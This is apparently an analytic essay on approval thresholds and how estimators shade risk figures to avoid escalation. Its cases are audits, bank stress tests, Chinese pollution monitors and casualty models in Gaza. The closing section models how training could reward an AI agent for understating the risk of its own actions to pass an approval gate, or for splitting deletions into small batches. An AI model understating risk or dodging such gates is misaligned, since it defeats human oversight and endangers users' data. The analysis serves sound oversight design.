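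Anthropic reported in September that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development, and acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already reviewed Anthropic's February assessment of the risks from automated research and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the assessment's conclusion.

Also in September, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. By mid-October six METR employees had such access at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings. METR takes no payment for this work, though it accepts free use of the companies' models.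 Anthropic does pay its first named evaluator, Accenture, which was already its business partner, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall well short of Altman's promise. For example, METR's first assessment covers a single training run, and another group's lasts six weeks. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October blamed their dismissals on their contact with evaluators, and that OpenAI disputes this.

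In October, METR's *Updates* announced that two outside researchers had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found new vulnerabilities. But both companies still choose who examines them.

### What independence costs

Duflo and colleagues estimated that the Gujarat reforms cost about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on pollution equipment, and produced about $7,300 per plant in benefits from cleaner air and water. They called these figures far from definitive, but even a third of the estimated benefit would exceed the cost.

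Delay did little harm in Gujarat because the factories kept running while the auditors worked, but a commander may lose his target while he waits for a second estimate. The organisation could save time by asking for one only when the first estimate reaches the threshold, but this would make shading more attractive. In the earlier model, if the wait for an independent estimate doubled the burden of escalation, the effective threshold would rise from 34 to 37. The second estimator therefore also has to check some cases where the first estimate fell below the threshold, perhaps through random audits after the event.

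An outsider may also know less. Suppose a distant analyst is right on average, but her errors have a standard deviation of 10 deaths. If a strike's true figure is 32, she will estimate 30 or more about 58% of the time, so she will catch most of the cases that a local estimator would hide by shading. But she will also send up for approval about 42% of strikes with a true figure of 28. Whether using her is worthwhile depends on how often the local staff shade their estimates. If they are honest and know the area well, using her makes the estimates worse.

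Longer assignments can reduce this problem. Duflo and colleagues suggest keeping an auditor with the same firm for more than a year where she needs time to learn its books. But the longer she stays, the more likely she is to become friendly with the people she is checking.

Dependence on the proposer's data is harder to fix. METR (2025) reports that the non-public evidence it received when reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report consisted of company documents, written answers and interviews with employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic's February 2026 case also relied substantially on internal tests and a staff survey that the company hadn't published in full. A reviewer who depends on the company for evidence can find weak arguments but may not notice that evidence is missing.

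An estimator can sometimes collect her own data, as the Gujarat auditors did. If she can't, she should at least be free to say what she couldn't confirm. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four evaluators, negotiated such a right. If its staff learn something from an OpenAI employee that they can't establish independently, they may not publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it. But if OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

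## Changing the threshold itself

An organisation can't always get a second estimate, but it can change the rule that gives the first estimator a reason to lower the figure. In the earlier example, escalation begins at 30 expected deaths and imposes a burden of 10 on the estimator. Lowering the figure carries a penalty of 0.4 times the square of the reduction, so an estimator whose honest figure is between 30 and 33 reports 29.

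### Random audits below the line

Suppose reviewers audit a share *p* of the estimates below the threshold and impose a penalty *F* on anyone they find shading a figure. An estimator with an honest figure of 30 gains 9.6 by reporting 29, because she avoids a burden of 10 and gives up 0.4. She will stop only if the expected penalty, *pF*, exceeds 9.6. If reviewers audit one case in ten, the penalty must exceed 96, nearly ten times the burden of escalation.

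Bigger lies are easier to deter because they already carry a larger penalty. An estimator whose honest figure is 33 gains only 3.6 by understating it. A penalty of 50 would stop her, but estimators with honest figures of 30, 31 and 32 would still understate theirs, so the effective threshold would fall only from 34 to 33.

Reviewers can save work by auditing only estimates near the threshold. If they checked only the 29s, however, estimators would write 28 instead. With a penalty of 96, the audit rates have to be slightly above these:

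| Figure reported when the honest estimate is 30 | Gain from shading | Chance of audit needed |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 9.6 | 10% |
| 28 | 8.4 | 8.75% |
| 27 | 6.4 | 6.7% |
| 26 | 3.6 | 3.75% |
| 25 | 0 | none |

With ten honest cases at each figure from 26 to 29, that comes to about three audits for every forty estimates.

The economic theory behind such checks goes back to *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979). In Townsend's model, a firm raises money from an investor for a project, and only the firm knows what the project earned. The investor can check, but this uses up resources. Townsend proved that where nobody checks, the firm's payment must be the same whatever it earned. If the payment varied, the firm would always claim the earnings that required the smallest payment. The best contract therefore resembles ordinary debt. The firm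 pays a fixed sum, and the investor checks only when the firm says it earned too little to pay.

In Townsend's contract, checks fall on the claims that a dishonest firm would like to make. Under an approval threshold, a proposer would like to claim low harm, but nobody checks low claims. Townsend's failing firm also does better by submitting to the check than by paying in full, whereas a proposer usually does worse by escalating than by keeping quiet. Auditing low estimates fixes the first problem, and making escalation less burdensome reduces the second.

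Townsend also showed that random checks can be better than certain ones, because the threat of a check can keep people honest at much less expense. If the penalty for lying had no limit, the chance of a check could fall almost to zero. In the strike example, reviewers could audit only one case in a thousand if the penalty were above 9,600.

Real penalties are much smaller than that. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) points out that an audit after the event lets the winner keep what he has already gained, which limits the punishment. A commander who understated the expected harm has already hit his target by the time anyone reviews the estimate.

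Auditors also make mistakes. Suppose the auditor's own estimate is right on average but has a standard deviation of 5, and she penalises anyone whose case she puts at 30 or more. She will catch a shaded 30 about half the time, so the penalty has to double to 192. But she will also penalise about 42% of the honest 29s she audits, so the expected penalty on each honest 29 is about 8, which is almost as bad as escalating. An organisation can avoid this by punishing only clear evidence, such as a building that the estimator left out, but it then has to tolerate some small shading.

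The best evidence on what audits achieve comes from road building in Indonesia. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in more than 600 villages that measured missing spending by comparing what officials said each road had cost with what independent engineers estimated it should have cost. Each project normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit, but officials in some villages learned before construction began that an audit was certain. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, missing spending fell from 27.7 to 19.2 percentage points.

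That is a substantial fall, but over two thirds of the problem remained even when everyone expected an audit. The auditors found violations in 90% of the villages they visited, but most were procedural, and they almost never had enough evidence to prosecute. In the example's terms, *p* was 1 but *F* was small. Proving that someone lowered a forecast is probably harder than proving that someone stole from a road budget.

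Audits can also be too rare. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, examined how the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) checked employers' injury records. OSHA used these records to choose which workplaces to inspect, so an employer had a reason to record few injuries. It audited about 250 of some 130,000 high-hazard worksites a year, or one in 520. At that rate, the penalty in the strike example would have to be about 5,000. (The real odds were better, because inspectors also looked at the records during ordinary inspections.)

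These audits put the records' accuracy above 90%, but GAO thought the audits were inadequate. They took place about two years after the injuries, and inspectors interviewed workers in only about half of the audits, although all their other evidence came from the employer. GAO also surveyed doctors, nurses and physician assistants who treated workers. More than a third said they had been pressured to give less treatment than a patient needed, so that nobody would have to record the injury. An auditor who compared the injury log with the medical file would not detect such a case, because the two would agree.

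An organisation with few auditors could instead watch for long runs of low estimates. *Optimal auditing and insurance in a dynamic model of tax compliance* studies taxpayers who start with low incomes and may later move permanently to high ones. In its model, the best policy is to begin audits only after a long enough run of low reports. This approach suits lasting hazards, such as a valve that an engineer has rated "medium" for six years while it corroded. It suits air strikes less well, because the casualties from one strike are a poor guide to those from the next.

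### Graduated scrutiny

Audits have to be severe in the example because so much depends on whether an estimate is 29 or 30. In *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024) studied how to divide a good among people who all want as much as possible when only a few of them can be audited. The best scheme combined targeted random audits with some distortion of the shares to keep people honest. An organisation could similarly make estimates just under a threshold less attractive, for example by requiring an extra hour of surveillance for strikes estimated at 27 to 29.

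A further step is to replace the single threshold with scrutiny that increases gradually. Suppose the burden is 1 for a report of 25, 2 for a report of 26, and so on up to 10 for a report of 34 or more. Lowering a figure by 1 now reduces the burden by 1 and carries a penalty of 0.4, for a net gain of 0.6. Lowering it by 2 reduces the burden by 2 but carries a penalty of 1.6, for a net gain of only 0.4. Estimators with honest figures from 25 to 34 will therefore all lower them by exactly 1.

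With ten cases at each figure, the records understate expected deaths by 100, the same as with the single threshold. But the consequences are milder, because a strike with an honest estimate of 33 now gets the scrutiny meant for an estimate of 32, whereas under the single threshold it escaped senior review completely.

The shading is also harder to detect. The records would contain twenty cases at 24, none at 34 and the normal ten at every figure in between, so an analyst looking for a spike at 29 would not find one. More cases need some review, because scrutiny now starts at 25.

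Most organisations that try to do this raise the burden in a few steps instead of smoothly, and each step is a small threshold. If the burden of 10 came in five steps of 2, spaced well apart, estimators would gain by lowering an estimate by 1 or 2 wherever that avoided a step. They would understate ten honest figures instead of four. Similarly, most of the false counts exposed at Chinese mines moved an accident down by just one class.

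### Using the upper end of a range

A single estimate doesn't show how unsure the estimator is. An organisation could instead ask for a number of deaths that has only a one in ten chance of being exceeded, and escalate the case if that number is 30 or more.

Suppose two strikes are each expected to kill 25 people. Surveillance of the first target has been good, so the standard deviation of the error is 2. Nobody knows who is at home at the second target, so the standard deviation is 6. If the errors are normally distributed, the upper figures are about 27.6 and 32.7, so only the second strike goes to the senior approver. That seems right, because the second strike is much more likely to kill 35 or 40 people.

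The estimator of the second strike can now get under the threshold without changing her estimate of 25, by lowering her stated standard deviation from 6 to below 3.9. People are often overconfident, so she may do this without noticing. A single bad outcome won't prove her wrong, because the method allows for one in ten.

The outcomes of many strikes, taken together, could prove her wrong. If the true standard deviation is 6 and she reports an upper figure just below 30, deaths will exceed it about 21% of the time instead of 10%. A reviewer would need accurate death counts from just over thirty such strikes for the difference to be twice its standard error.

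Under a range-based rule, more cases also need approval unless the organisation raises the threshold. When the standard deviation is 6, every strike with an estimate of 23 or more deaths would need approval. To keep requiring approval for such strikes only from an expected 30 deaths, the organisation would have to raise the threshold to about 38.

Banks already use this design in value at risk, which is the upper end of a range of losses. JPMorgan's new model showed that the organisation then has to stop proposers from choosing how to calculate the range.

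### Hiding or varying the number

Estimators can't aim for 29 if they don't know the threshold is 30. But if it stays at 30, they will find out, because they can see which of their cases were sent up for approval. If the threshold is between 20 and 40, a person who chooses her test cases well can find it with five of them. Colleagues who share their results will find it sooner.

Drawing a new threshold for each case prevents this. Suppose a computer picks the threshold at random from the whole numbers 25 to 34 after the estimator has submitted her figure. A report of 25 then has a one in ten chance of escalation, a report of 26 has a two in ten chance, and a report of 34 is certain to be escalated. The expected burdens are 1, 2 and so on up to 10, the same as with graduated scrutiny, so estimators who care only about the average will again shade their reports by 1.

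The drawback of a hidden threshold that varies is that similar cases get different treatment. A strike estimated at 26 may wait for a general while one estimated at 33 goes ahead, and a commander who loses a target during the wait will find the rule hard to respect. Junior officers also need to know what they have authority to approve, so somebody else has to compare each estimate with the hidden threshold before they can act.

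The US bank stress test is the nearest thing to a long trial of secrecy. Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how much large banks would lose in a severe recession, and the results affect how much capital they must hold. For years it kept parts of its models secret. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) quotes Daniel Tarullo, a former Fed governor, who warned in 2016 that full disclosure would let banks tailor their portfolios to the model and take risks that it didn't capture well. The Fed hid its method of estimation rather than the threshold, but for the same reason.

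Secrecy can also deter useful actions. Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, modelled a bank that doesn't know how the regulator will judge an investment. The bank may avoid investments that would benefit society because it fears failing the test. The regulator can correct this by making the test easier, but in some conditions revealing part of its model works better. A commander who doesn't know the threshold may likewise drop a justified strike because he guesses it will be refused or delayed.

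Critics also dispute that all "gaming" is bad. In a paper on the Boston Fed's website, Guynn argues that much of it looks exactly like compliance, as when drivers average 74.9 miles an hour where the limit is 75. This is a fair point about mitigation, which the rule is meant to encourage. Guynn finds the concern about gaming more persuasive when banks change the test result without changing their real risk, which is the equivalent of shading, but still doesn't think it justifies secrecy.

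Supporters of secrecy point to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies that the US government rescued in 2008. According to Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?*, their regulator had to publish its stress test in full, and the test never exposed their huge shortage of capital. In a statement published by the Federal Reserve (2025), Governor Michael Barr said the regulator spent more than five years taking public comments on its models and then never updated them. An old model could have missed the danger even if nobody had exploited it, so the case is better evidence of the drawbacks of a slow public process than of gaming.

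On 30 September, the Federal Reserve (2026) nevertheless finalised changes that make its stress test models and scenarios public. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the vote was 6–1. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) had opposed publication because he expected it to weaken the modelling and lead banks to game the tests. Future tests may show whether he was right, though it will be hard to tell whether banks have become safer or have just learned the model.

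### Caps on the total

A cap on cumulative harm is the natural answer to splitting. Suppose a commander may approve strikes estimated to kill fewer than 30 people, but only until the estimates add up to 120 in a month. Dividing a strike that would kill 40 people into two that would kill 20 each no longer helps much, because together they still count as 40 toward the cap. He can approve four strikes estimated at 29 deaths each, but a fifth of the same size needs a superior's approval.

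The cap also gives him a reason to save his authority for the most important strikes, as the spending account does for the manager in Malenko's model.

But he now gains by lowering every estimate, including the small ones. Suppose that once the allowance runs out, each further strike brings the full burden of 10, and that a typical strike uses up 20 deaths of the allowance. Each death he leaves out of an estimate then avoids a burden of about 0.5. The penalty for lowering any figure by 1 is 0.4, so he benefits from reporting 11 instead of 12.

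He can also shift a strike to another month or charge it to another unit's allowance. As with China's yearly death ceilings, the temptation will be strongest near the deadline. A rolling total for the past thirty days would remove the deadline, but a strike on the 28th may still need a general's approval when an identical strike on the 3rd did not.

### Making escalation easier

All of these designs leave the proposer with a reason to avoid the approver, which an organisation can also reduce directly by making escalation less burdensome. If the burden of escalation falls from 10 to 2, estimators shade only estimates of 30 and 31, and the effective threshold drops from 34 to 32. If the burden falls below 0.4, nobody in the model gains by shading.

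Delay is the best part of the burden to cut, because it falls equally on good and bad proposals. Suppose delay accounts for 8 of the 10, and hard questions from the approver for the other 2. An organisation that keeps a senior officer on duty day and night can remove most of the 8 and still ask the questions. This is expensive, because covering all 168 hours of the week takes more than four people working 40 hours each, even before allowing for holidays and illness.

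A cheaper method is to set a deadline and count a case as approved if nobody answers within two hours. But proposers will soon learn to send difficult cases when the approver is asleep. An organisation could instead pass unanswered cases to a deputy, which keeps the deadline without approving anything by default.

Escalating decisions can become too easy. If a phone call shifts the blame to a general, cautious officers will phone about everything, and the general will stop listening. Commanders also have less reason to make a strike safer, as the earlier example of changing the hour showed. There is little evidence from practice, and it comes mostly from Gersten, who openly asked for higher casualty limits when he could get them with a phone call.

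### Scoring estimators against outcomes

Organisations can also reward accuracy. Under a *proper scoring rule*, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The best-known example is the *Brier score*, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

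Suppose an engineer believes that a valve has a 30% chance of leaking this year. If she reports 30%, she will score 0.49 if it leaks and 0.09 if it doesn't, so her expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21. If she reports 10% to avoid escalation, her expected score rises to 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01, or 0.25. The increase of 0.04 is the square of the gap between 30% and 10%, and any other gap between her belief and her report would also raise her expected score by the square of that gap.

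Squared error works in the same way for a number of deaths, so scoring adds to the model's existing penalty for shading, which also grows with the square of the gap between the honest estimate and the reported one. But to stop an estimator from reporting 29 instead of 30, the score would have to add a penalty of more than 9.6 times the squared error. If actual deaths have a standard deviation of 15, an honest estimator would then receive an average penalty of about 2,160 per strike through chance alone. The organisation could raise her basic pay to offset the average penalty, but her income would still depend almost entirely on luck.

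Scoring is even less useful when harm is rare. If an analyst puts the yearly chance of a reactor accident at one in a million when she believes it is one in 100,000, her expected Brier score worsens by less than one ten-billionth of a point.

Scoring estimators on the accuracy of their forecasts can do damage if nobody counts the harm properly. Suppose an estimator expects a strike to kill 30 people but knows that investigators usually find only half of the dead. She will get the best score by forecasting 15, so the scheme would reward her for an estimate that also avoids escalation.

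Escalation often prevents or changes the outcome that would have tested the estimate. If a general refuses a strike, nobody can learn whether the estimate of 33 deaths was right. If he approves it with a smaller bomb and ten people die, the estimator seems alarmist, although her warning may have saved 23 lives. Reviewers should therefore compare the outcome with a new estimate for the revised plan. This doesn't help with refused strikes. A bank can approve a few doubtful loans at random to see how many default, but it would be wrong to launch refused strikes just to test the estimates.

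Scores are most useful where outcomes are frequent, quick and hard to dispute, as in lending. Gujarat's bonus for pollution auditors avoided some of these problems by scoring the auditors' readings against a second measurement.

### Abolishing the number

If a numerical threshold encourages staff to lower their estimates, an organisation might drop it and tell them to escalate any case that seems serious. Nobody would then gain by writing 29 instead of 33, so estimates might become more honest and more useful for planning. Staff could also escalate a strike expected to kill five people at a hospital, and approve one expected to kill thirty of the guards' relatives at a vital command post, if they thought the first raised harder questions.

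However, the proposer now decides whether his own case seems serious. He still has the same reasons to avoid delay and refusal, but he no longer has to lower a figure to do so. An auditor could in principle show that an officer who wrote 29 when he believed 33 had broken a rule, but an officer who decides that 33 isn't serious enough to mention has only exercised his judgement. Junior staff who want to escalate also can no longer tell an impatient commander that the rule leaves them no choice.

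Removing a threshold also prevents outsiders from checking whether estimates cluster below it. The Pentagon removed its casualty cut-off in 2018, but nobody has published comparable figures from before and after, so we can't tell from that case whether the gains are larger than the losses.

Judgement should work best where staff care about harm almost as much as their superiors do, or where there are so few cases that a senior official can read them all. With thousands of cases and staff under pressure to act, it is likely to let more of the dangerous cases through. An organisation can also keep a numerical threshold and add judgement, as the White House does when it reviews regulations. In operations that last longer than a week, a general could receive a weekly list of estimates below 30 and pick out cases to examine.

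### Which designs work together

Easier escalation and random audits work better together, because easier escalation reduces the penalty needed to deter low estimates. When escalation is a burden of 10, an audit rate of one in ten needs a penalty above 96. When the burden is 1, the gain from lowering an estimate from 30 to 29 falls to 0.6, and a penalty above 6 is enough. An organisation can impose a penalty that small without having to prove a crime. *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about dividing an estate among people who may exaggerate their claims. The rule that made exaggeration least profitable also needed the fewest audits, at least when audits uncovered the truth.

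Graduated scrutiny helps audits in the same way. On the smooth slope, shading by 1 also gains 0.6, so the same small penalty works, although auditors have to cover reports from 24 to 33. A range-based threshold works well with scoring because the easiest way to cheat is to claim too narrow a range, and a record of how often deaths exceed the upper figure can reveal this.

Heavy penalties can make honest estimators exaggerate when escalation is easy. In the example with the fallible auditor, a penalty of 192 gave an estimator who honestly reported 29 an expected loss of about 8. If escalation is a burden of only 1, she will report 30 to be safe, and the approver will receive many cases that belonged below the threshold. An organisation that makes escalation easier should therefore also cut the penalty. With the same auditor and a burden of 1, any penalty above 12 would deter shading. A penalty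 just above 12 would give the honest estimator an expected loss of about 0.5, too little to make her exaggerate.

A hidden threshold defeats much of the purpose of a cumulative cap, because a commander can't save an allowance whose size he doesn't know. The cap also makes auditing harder. Commanders then gain from lowering even an estimate of 12, so auditors can no longer concentrate on estimates just below 30. If commanders rarely split strikes, an organisation may do better to leave out the cap and have auditors look for strikes that should have counted as one.

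## When software makes the estimate

Every design so far assumes that the estimator is a person who would rather avoid the approver. Software now makes some of these estimates, and a computer program doesn't resent a general's questions or worry about a performance review. But people who do worry about such things may still choose the software, feed it data or train it. How much they can influence the figure depends on which kind of estimator it is:

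- An *instrument* measures something that already exists, such as smoke in the air.
- A *fixed model* puts every case through the same formula, such as one that multiplies a building's floor area by the usual number of residents.
- A *trained agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks, has learned from rewards for completing them, and also estimates the risk of its own next step.

### Automatic air monitors in China

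Chinese cities used to report their own air quality. From about 2008 to 2012 they counted "Blue Sky Days", when pollution stayed below a cut-off. According to Lin Yang's (2026) discussion of *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Ghanem and Zhang later found that reported readings bunched at this cut-off. The central government then built a network of about 1,500 stations that measured pollution and sent in the readings automatically.

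*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported pollution just before and after each city's monitoring became automatic. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of small particles in the air, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were correct, the earlier reports had been about 26% too low.

Actual pollution is unlikely to jump on the day a city connects a new machine. The cities also switched on different days, so a spell of bad weather can't explain the rise. If the new equipment gave higher readings than the old, that should have affected all cities in much the same way. But in a 2020 working paper with the same title, Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities and in those with air that was actually dirtier, where officials had more to hide.

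The low figures probably also harmed people who relied on them. After automation, online searches for face masks and air filters increased, and such searches predict purchases well. Residents had apparently been buying too little protection because they thought the air was cleaner than it was.

Automation made it harder to record false numbers, but officials could still interfere with the equipment. In a 2018 case in Linfen, people blocked the monitors' air inlets, sprayed water on the sensors, pointed electric fans at the sampling ports and restarted equipment at night. Lin Yang reports that this lowered the readings by 30–50%. The authorities detained sixteen people, including environmental officials and staff of the company that ran the stations, and a former director received a two-year prison sentence.

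That company was there because of an earlier attempt to prevent interference. In late 2016 the central government took the stations away from local governments and gave them to six private firms that it had selected. Fisman and Wang, who had studied China's death ceilings, examined the results with a third economist, Naide Ye. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that local governments began to give a disproportionate number of other contracts to whichever firm ran their city's monitors. After a city signed such a contract, the pollution readings from its ground monitors fell, but satellite measurements of its air didn't change.

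The effect came mainly from cities whose officials were young enough to hope for promotion. The researchers roughly calculated that collusion cancelled 65–130% of the reform's benefits in the affected cities. An estimator can therefore end up serving the local government even when the central government chooses and pays it.

Lin Yang doubts the evidence for collusion is this strong. A city might hire the same firm for its other monitors because the firm is already there. The contracts were also small compared with what a firm would lose if the central government caught it cheating. The satellite data cover areas about 10 kilometres across, so they could miss a real improvement near a station, for example if polluting businesses moved a few kilometres away.

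That last possibility would reduce the harm, but only where the instrument can detect it. Lin Yang cites other research that found automatic monitoring led cities to reduce pollution near the stations in particular. Even if the collusion was real, Lin Yang argues, the reform may have helped, because a local government that could once alter readings without spending anything now had to award a contract to do so.

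Deaths that haven't happened yet must be forecast, but instruments can measure some of the inputs, such as how many mobile phones are in a district. A fixed model can then turn these inputs into an estimate. The Israeli military reportedly did this in Gaza.

### Casualty limits in Gaza

The New York Times reported in December 2024 that the Israeli military had loosened its rules of engagement within hours of the Hamas attack on 7 October 2023. According to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024), the newspaper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to select or check targets. They said the change let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians.

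In earlier conflicts, officers approved most strikes only after deciding that no civilians would be hurt. The limit was sometimes five and rarely ten or more, according to Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims*, which summarised the investigation. The new figure was an approval threshold, since senior officers could still authorise strikes above it. In a few cases, they approved strikes on Hamas leaders knowing that the strikes could endanger more than 100 civilians.

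On 8 October the military also set a daily cap of 500 on the total number of civilians its strikes could put at risk, but removed the cap two days later. The cap would have allowed 25 strikes a day at the limit of 20 civilians each. Military sources told the New York Times that it had been a precaution, but Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Military Academy, thought mid-level officers might have read it as a quota. Officers can read a cap that way if they think any unused allowance is wasted.

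An investigation published in April 2024 by two Israeli news sites, +972 Magazine and Local Call, gave a similar but not identical account, citing six unnamed intelligence officers. In the text reproduced by the AI Incident Database, one officer put the initial limit for a junior militant at 20 civilians and another put it at 15. The second officer said the limit fell to five after a week, which made attacks "really difficult" when a whole family was at home, and that commanders later raised it again. The New York Times reported that the military halved the limit for low-level targets from November. The limit may have varied between units or from week to week, so we can't tell exactly which strikes needed higher approval.

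### How the software counted civilians

The +972 investigation, which Green Social Thought reprinted, describes how the software estimated the number of people in a house. The software first calculated how many had lived there before the war, using the size of the building and a list of residents. It then reduced this number by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had supposedly left. If half had left, the software counted five people in a house that normally held ten.

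In previous wars, intelligence staff spent a lot of time checking how many people were in a house. The officers said the army now skipped this step to save time, and one called the model "not connected to reality". He described the bombing of a house where several families were hiding without the army's knowledge. He also said the army knew such errors could happen but used the model because it was faster.

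The New York Times likewise reported that the military often relied on a crude statistical model, based mainly on phone use across a wide area instead of surveillance of a particular building. Human Rights Watch (2024) explained that phone data could be misleading because locating a phone by the towers it connects to is imprecise, and because many people in Gaza could no longer charge their phones after Israel cut off the electricity. A district could therefore look empty when many people were still there.

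Human Rights Watch also found data that the military had apparently published by mistake in the source code of its evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and gave population figures that matched a census from about ten years before. Human Rights Watch couldn't confirm how the military used the data, but thought it resembled the data described in press accounts of the military's monitoring system.

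A model like this can give low estimates for the houses that the army bombs even if its figures are right for the whole neighbourhood. Suppose 100 houses each held ten people before the war and half the families have since left, so 50 houses still hold ten people and 50 are empty. The software assigns five people to every house, which gives the correct total of 500. But +972 reported that the army used tracking software to learn when a target had entered his family home. If the army strikes only then, and the target usually lives with his family, it will mostly strike houses that hold ten people. The estimate for each of those houses is half the true figure, even though the inputs are correct.

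The error would be smaller if many men stayed behind after their families fled, and larger if relatives from other districts moved in. With a limit of five, the error could determine whether a junior officer was allowed to approve the strike.

The Israeli military (IDF) disputes much of this. It acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules had changed after 7 October, but said that it had consistently used lawful methods. It told +972 that it examined each target individually, and told the Guardian that it used "a variety of assessment methods" and intelligence to make its assessments of civilian harm as accurate as possible. It also correctly pointed out that the legality of a commander's decision depends on what he knew before the strike, not on the result. But an organisation that wants accurate forecasts has to look at the results too.

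According to +972's sources, the army had checked how many civilians died after strikes in earlier wars, but it mostly stopped doing so for junior targets. They said staff now learned whether the building had been destroyed and moved on to the next target. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* reports that Airwars documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. Without the army's estimates for those strikes, we can't tell how many of them were expected to kill fewer.

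### Where the pressure goes

None of this proves that anyone deliberately lowered the estimates. The sources describe a model that the army chose because it was quick, and nobody in these accounts says that officers wanted low figures to avoid seeking their superiors' approval. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also concluded that the military seemed to use AI more for speed than for accuracy. An officer who wanted to bomb a house of ten people had no reason to understate the number when the limit was 20, though he would have had more reason when it was five.

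A fixed model makes it harder for an analyst to lower the estimate in a single case. If the limit is 20 and every case uses the same formula and population list, she can't leave out a family because the total came to 21. The pressure to keep estimates low then shifts to whoever chooses the formula and the shared inputs. Suppose a building had 48 residents before the war. If the model assumes that half the neighbourhood has left, the estimate is 24, which is over the limit. If somebody raises the share who left to 60%, the estimate falls to about 19. That change lowers the estimate for every building in the neighbourhood by a fifth, and it may look like a routine update.

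The choice of method can be biased without anyone planning it, as with JPMorgan's new risk model. A fast model that gives low estimates of harm lets an army begin striking at once, while one that gives high estimates would send many more cases to senior officers, who would soon ask whether it was accurate.

The military's records could help to show whether this happened in Gaza, but nobody outside the military appears to have them. If, just after the limit fell to five, officials raised their estimate of the share of residents who had left, and phone data showed no matching movement of people, that would be good evidence of shading. Berg and colleagues applied the same test to loan officers when the bank moved its cut-off.

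The one real advantage of fixed models over human estimators is that anyone with access can rerun them. Before an organisation adopts a new version, somebody outside the unit can apply both versions to the last few hundred cases and count how many would newly fall below the threshold. If 80 would, and there is no evidence that the old version's estimates were too high, the organisation should find out why before it switches. This comparison wouldn't have corrected the Gaza model's confusion between a neighbourhood and a house, which only checks of actual houses could reveal.

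### AI agents that assess their own actions

People now let AI agents edit files, send messages and run programs, often under rules that resemble approval thresholds. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "approval gate" that blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. The gate sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, has five permission levels, ranging from asking before every dangerous action to never asking.

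Huang and Zhou point out that too many requests cause "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" without reading. They also warn that actions can be safe individually but dangerous together, and suggest limiting an agent's total budget and access. An agent that deletes 10,000 records in a hundred small batches might pass a gate that would have stopped a single large deletion.

If a separate program rates the risk, the agent can affect the rating only through its actions and how it describes them. The incentive is more direct if the agent estimates the risk itself. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, a 2026 paper, applies to AI the standard economic account of delegation to a better-informed agent. An agent that has just read a company's database may know much better than its user whether a change could destroy something.

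### How training can favour a low estimate

Suppose developers train an agent to maintain databases. Before each change, the agent reports the chance that the change will destroy data. If it reports 5% or more, a gate sends the change to a person, who prevents any harm. Escalation lowers the agent's reward by 0.3 because the task takes longer. If the agent goes ahead and destroys data, its reward falls by 3.

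Now suppose the honest figure for a change is 7%. If the agent reports 7%, it loses 0.3. If it reports 4%, it goes ahead and loses 3 in 7% of cases, or 0.21 on average. The false report loses 0.09 less, so training will favour it.

If *p* is the true chance of harm, *L* the penalty for harm and *c* the loss from escalating, the average loss from going ahead is *pL*. The agent therefore does better by going ahead whenever *p* is less than *c*/*L*. With *c* at 0.3 and *L* at 3, the effective threshold is 10%, twice the written threshold of 5%. For honesty to be the agent's better choice whenever *p* is above 5%, *c*/*L* must be no more than 5%, which requires a penalty of at least 6. If the developers notice only half of the harms, the penalty must be at least 12.

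| Charge for each harm noticed | Effective threshold if developers notice every harm | Effective threshold if they notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 20% |
| 6 | 5% | 10% |
| 12 | 2.5% | 5% |

Developers can't simply set a very high charge to be safe. If the charge is 12 and they notice every harm, the agent gains by escalating any change with a risk above 2.5%. It will learn to report 3% as 5%, which adds to approval fatigue.

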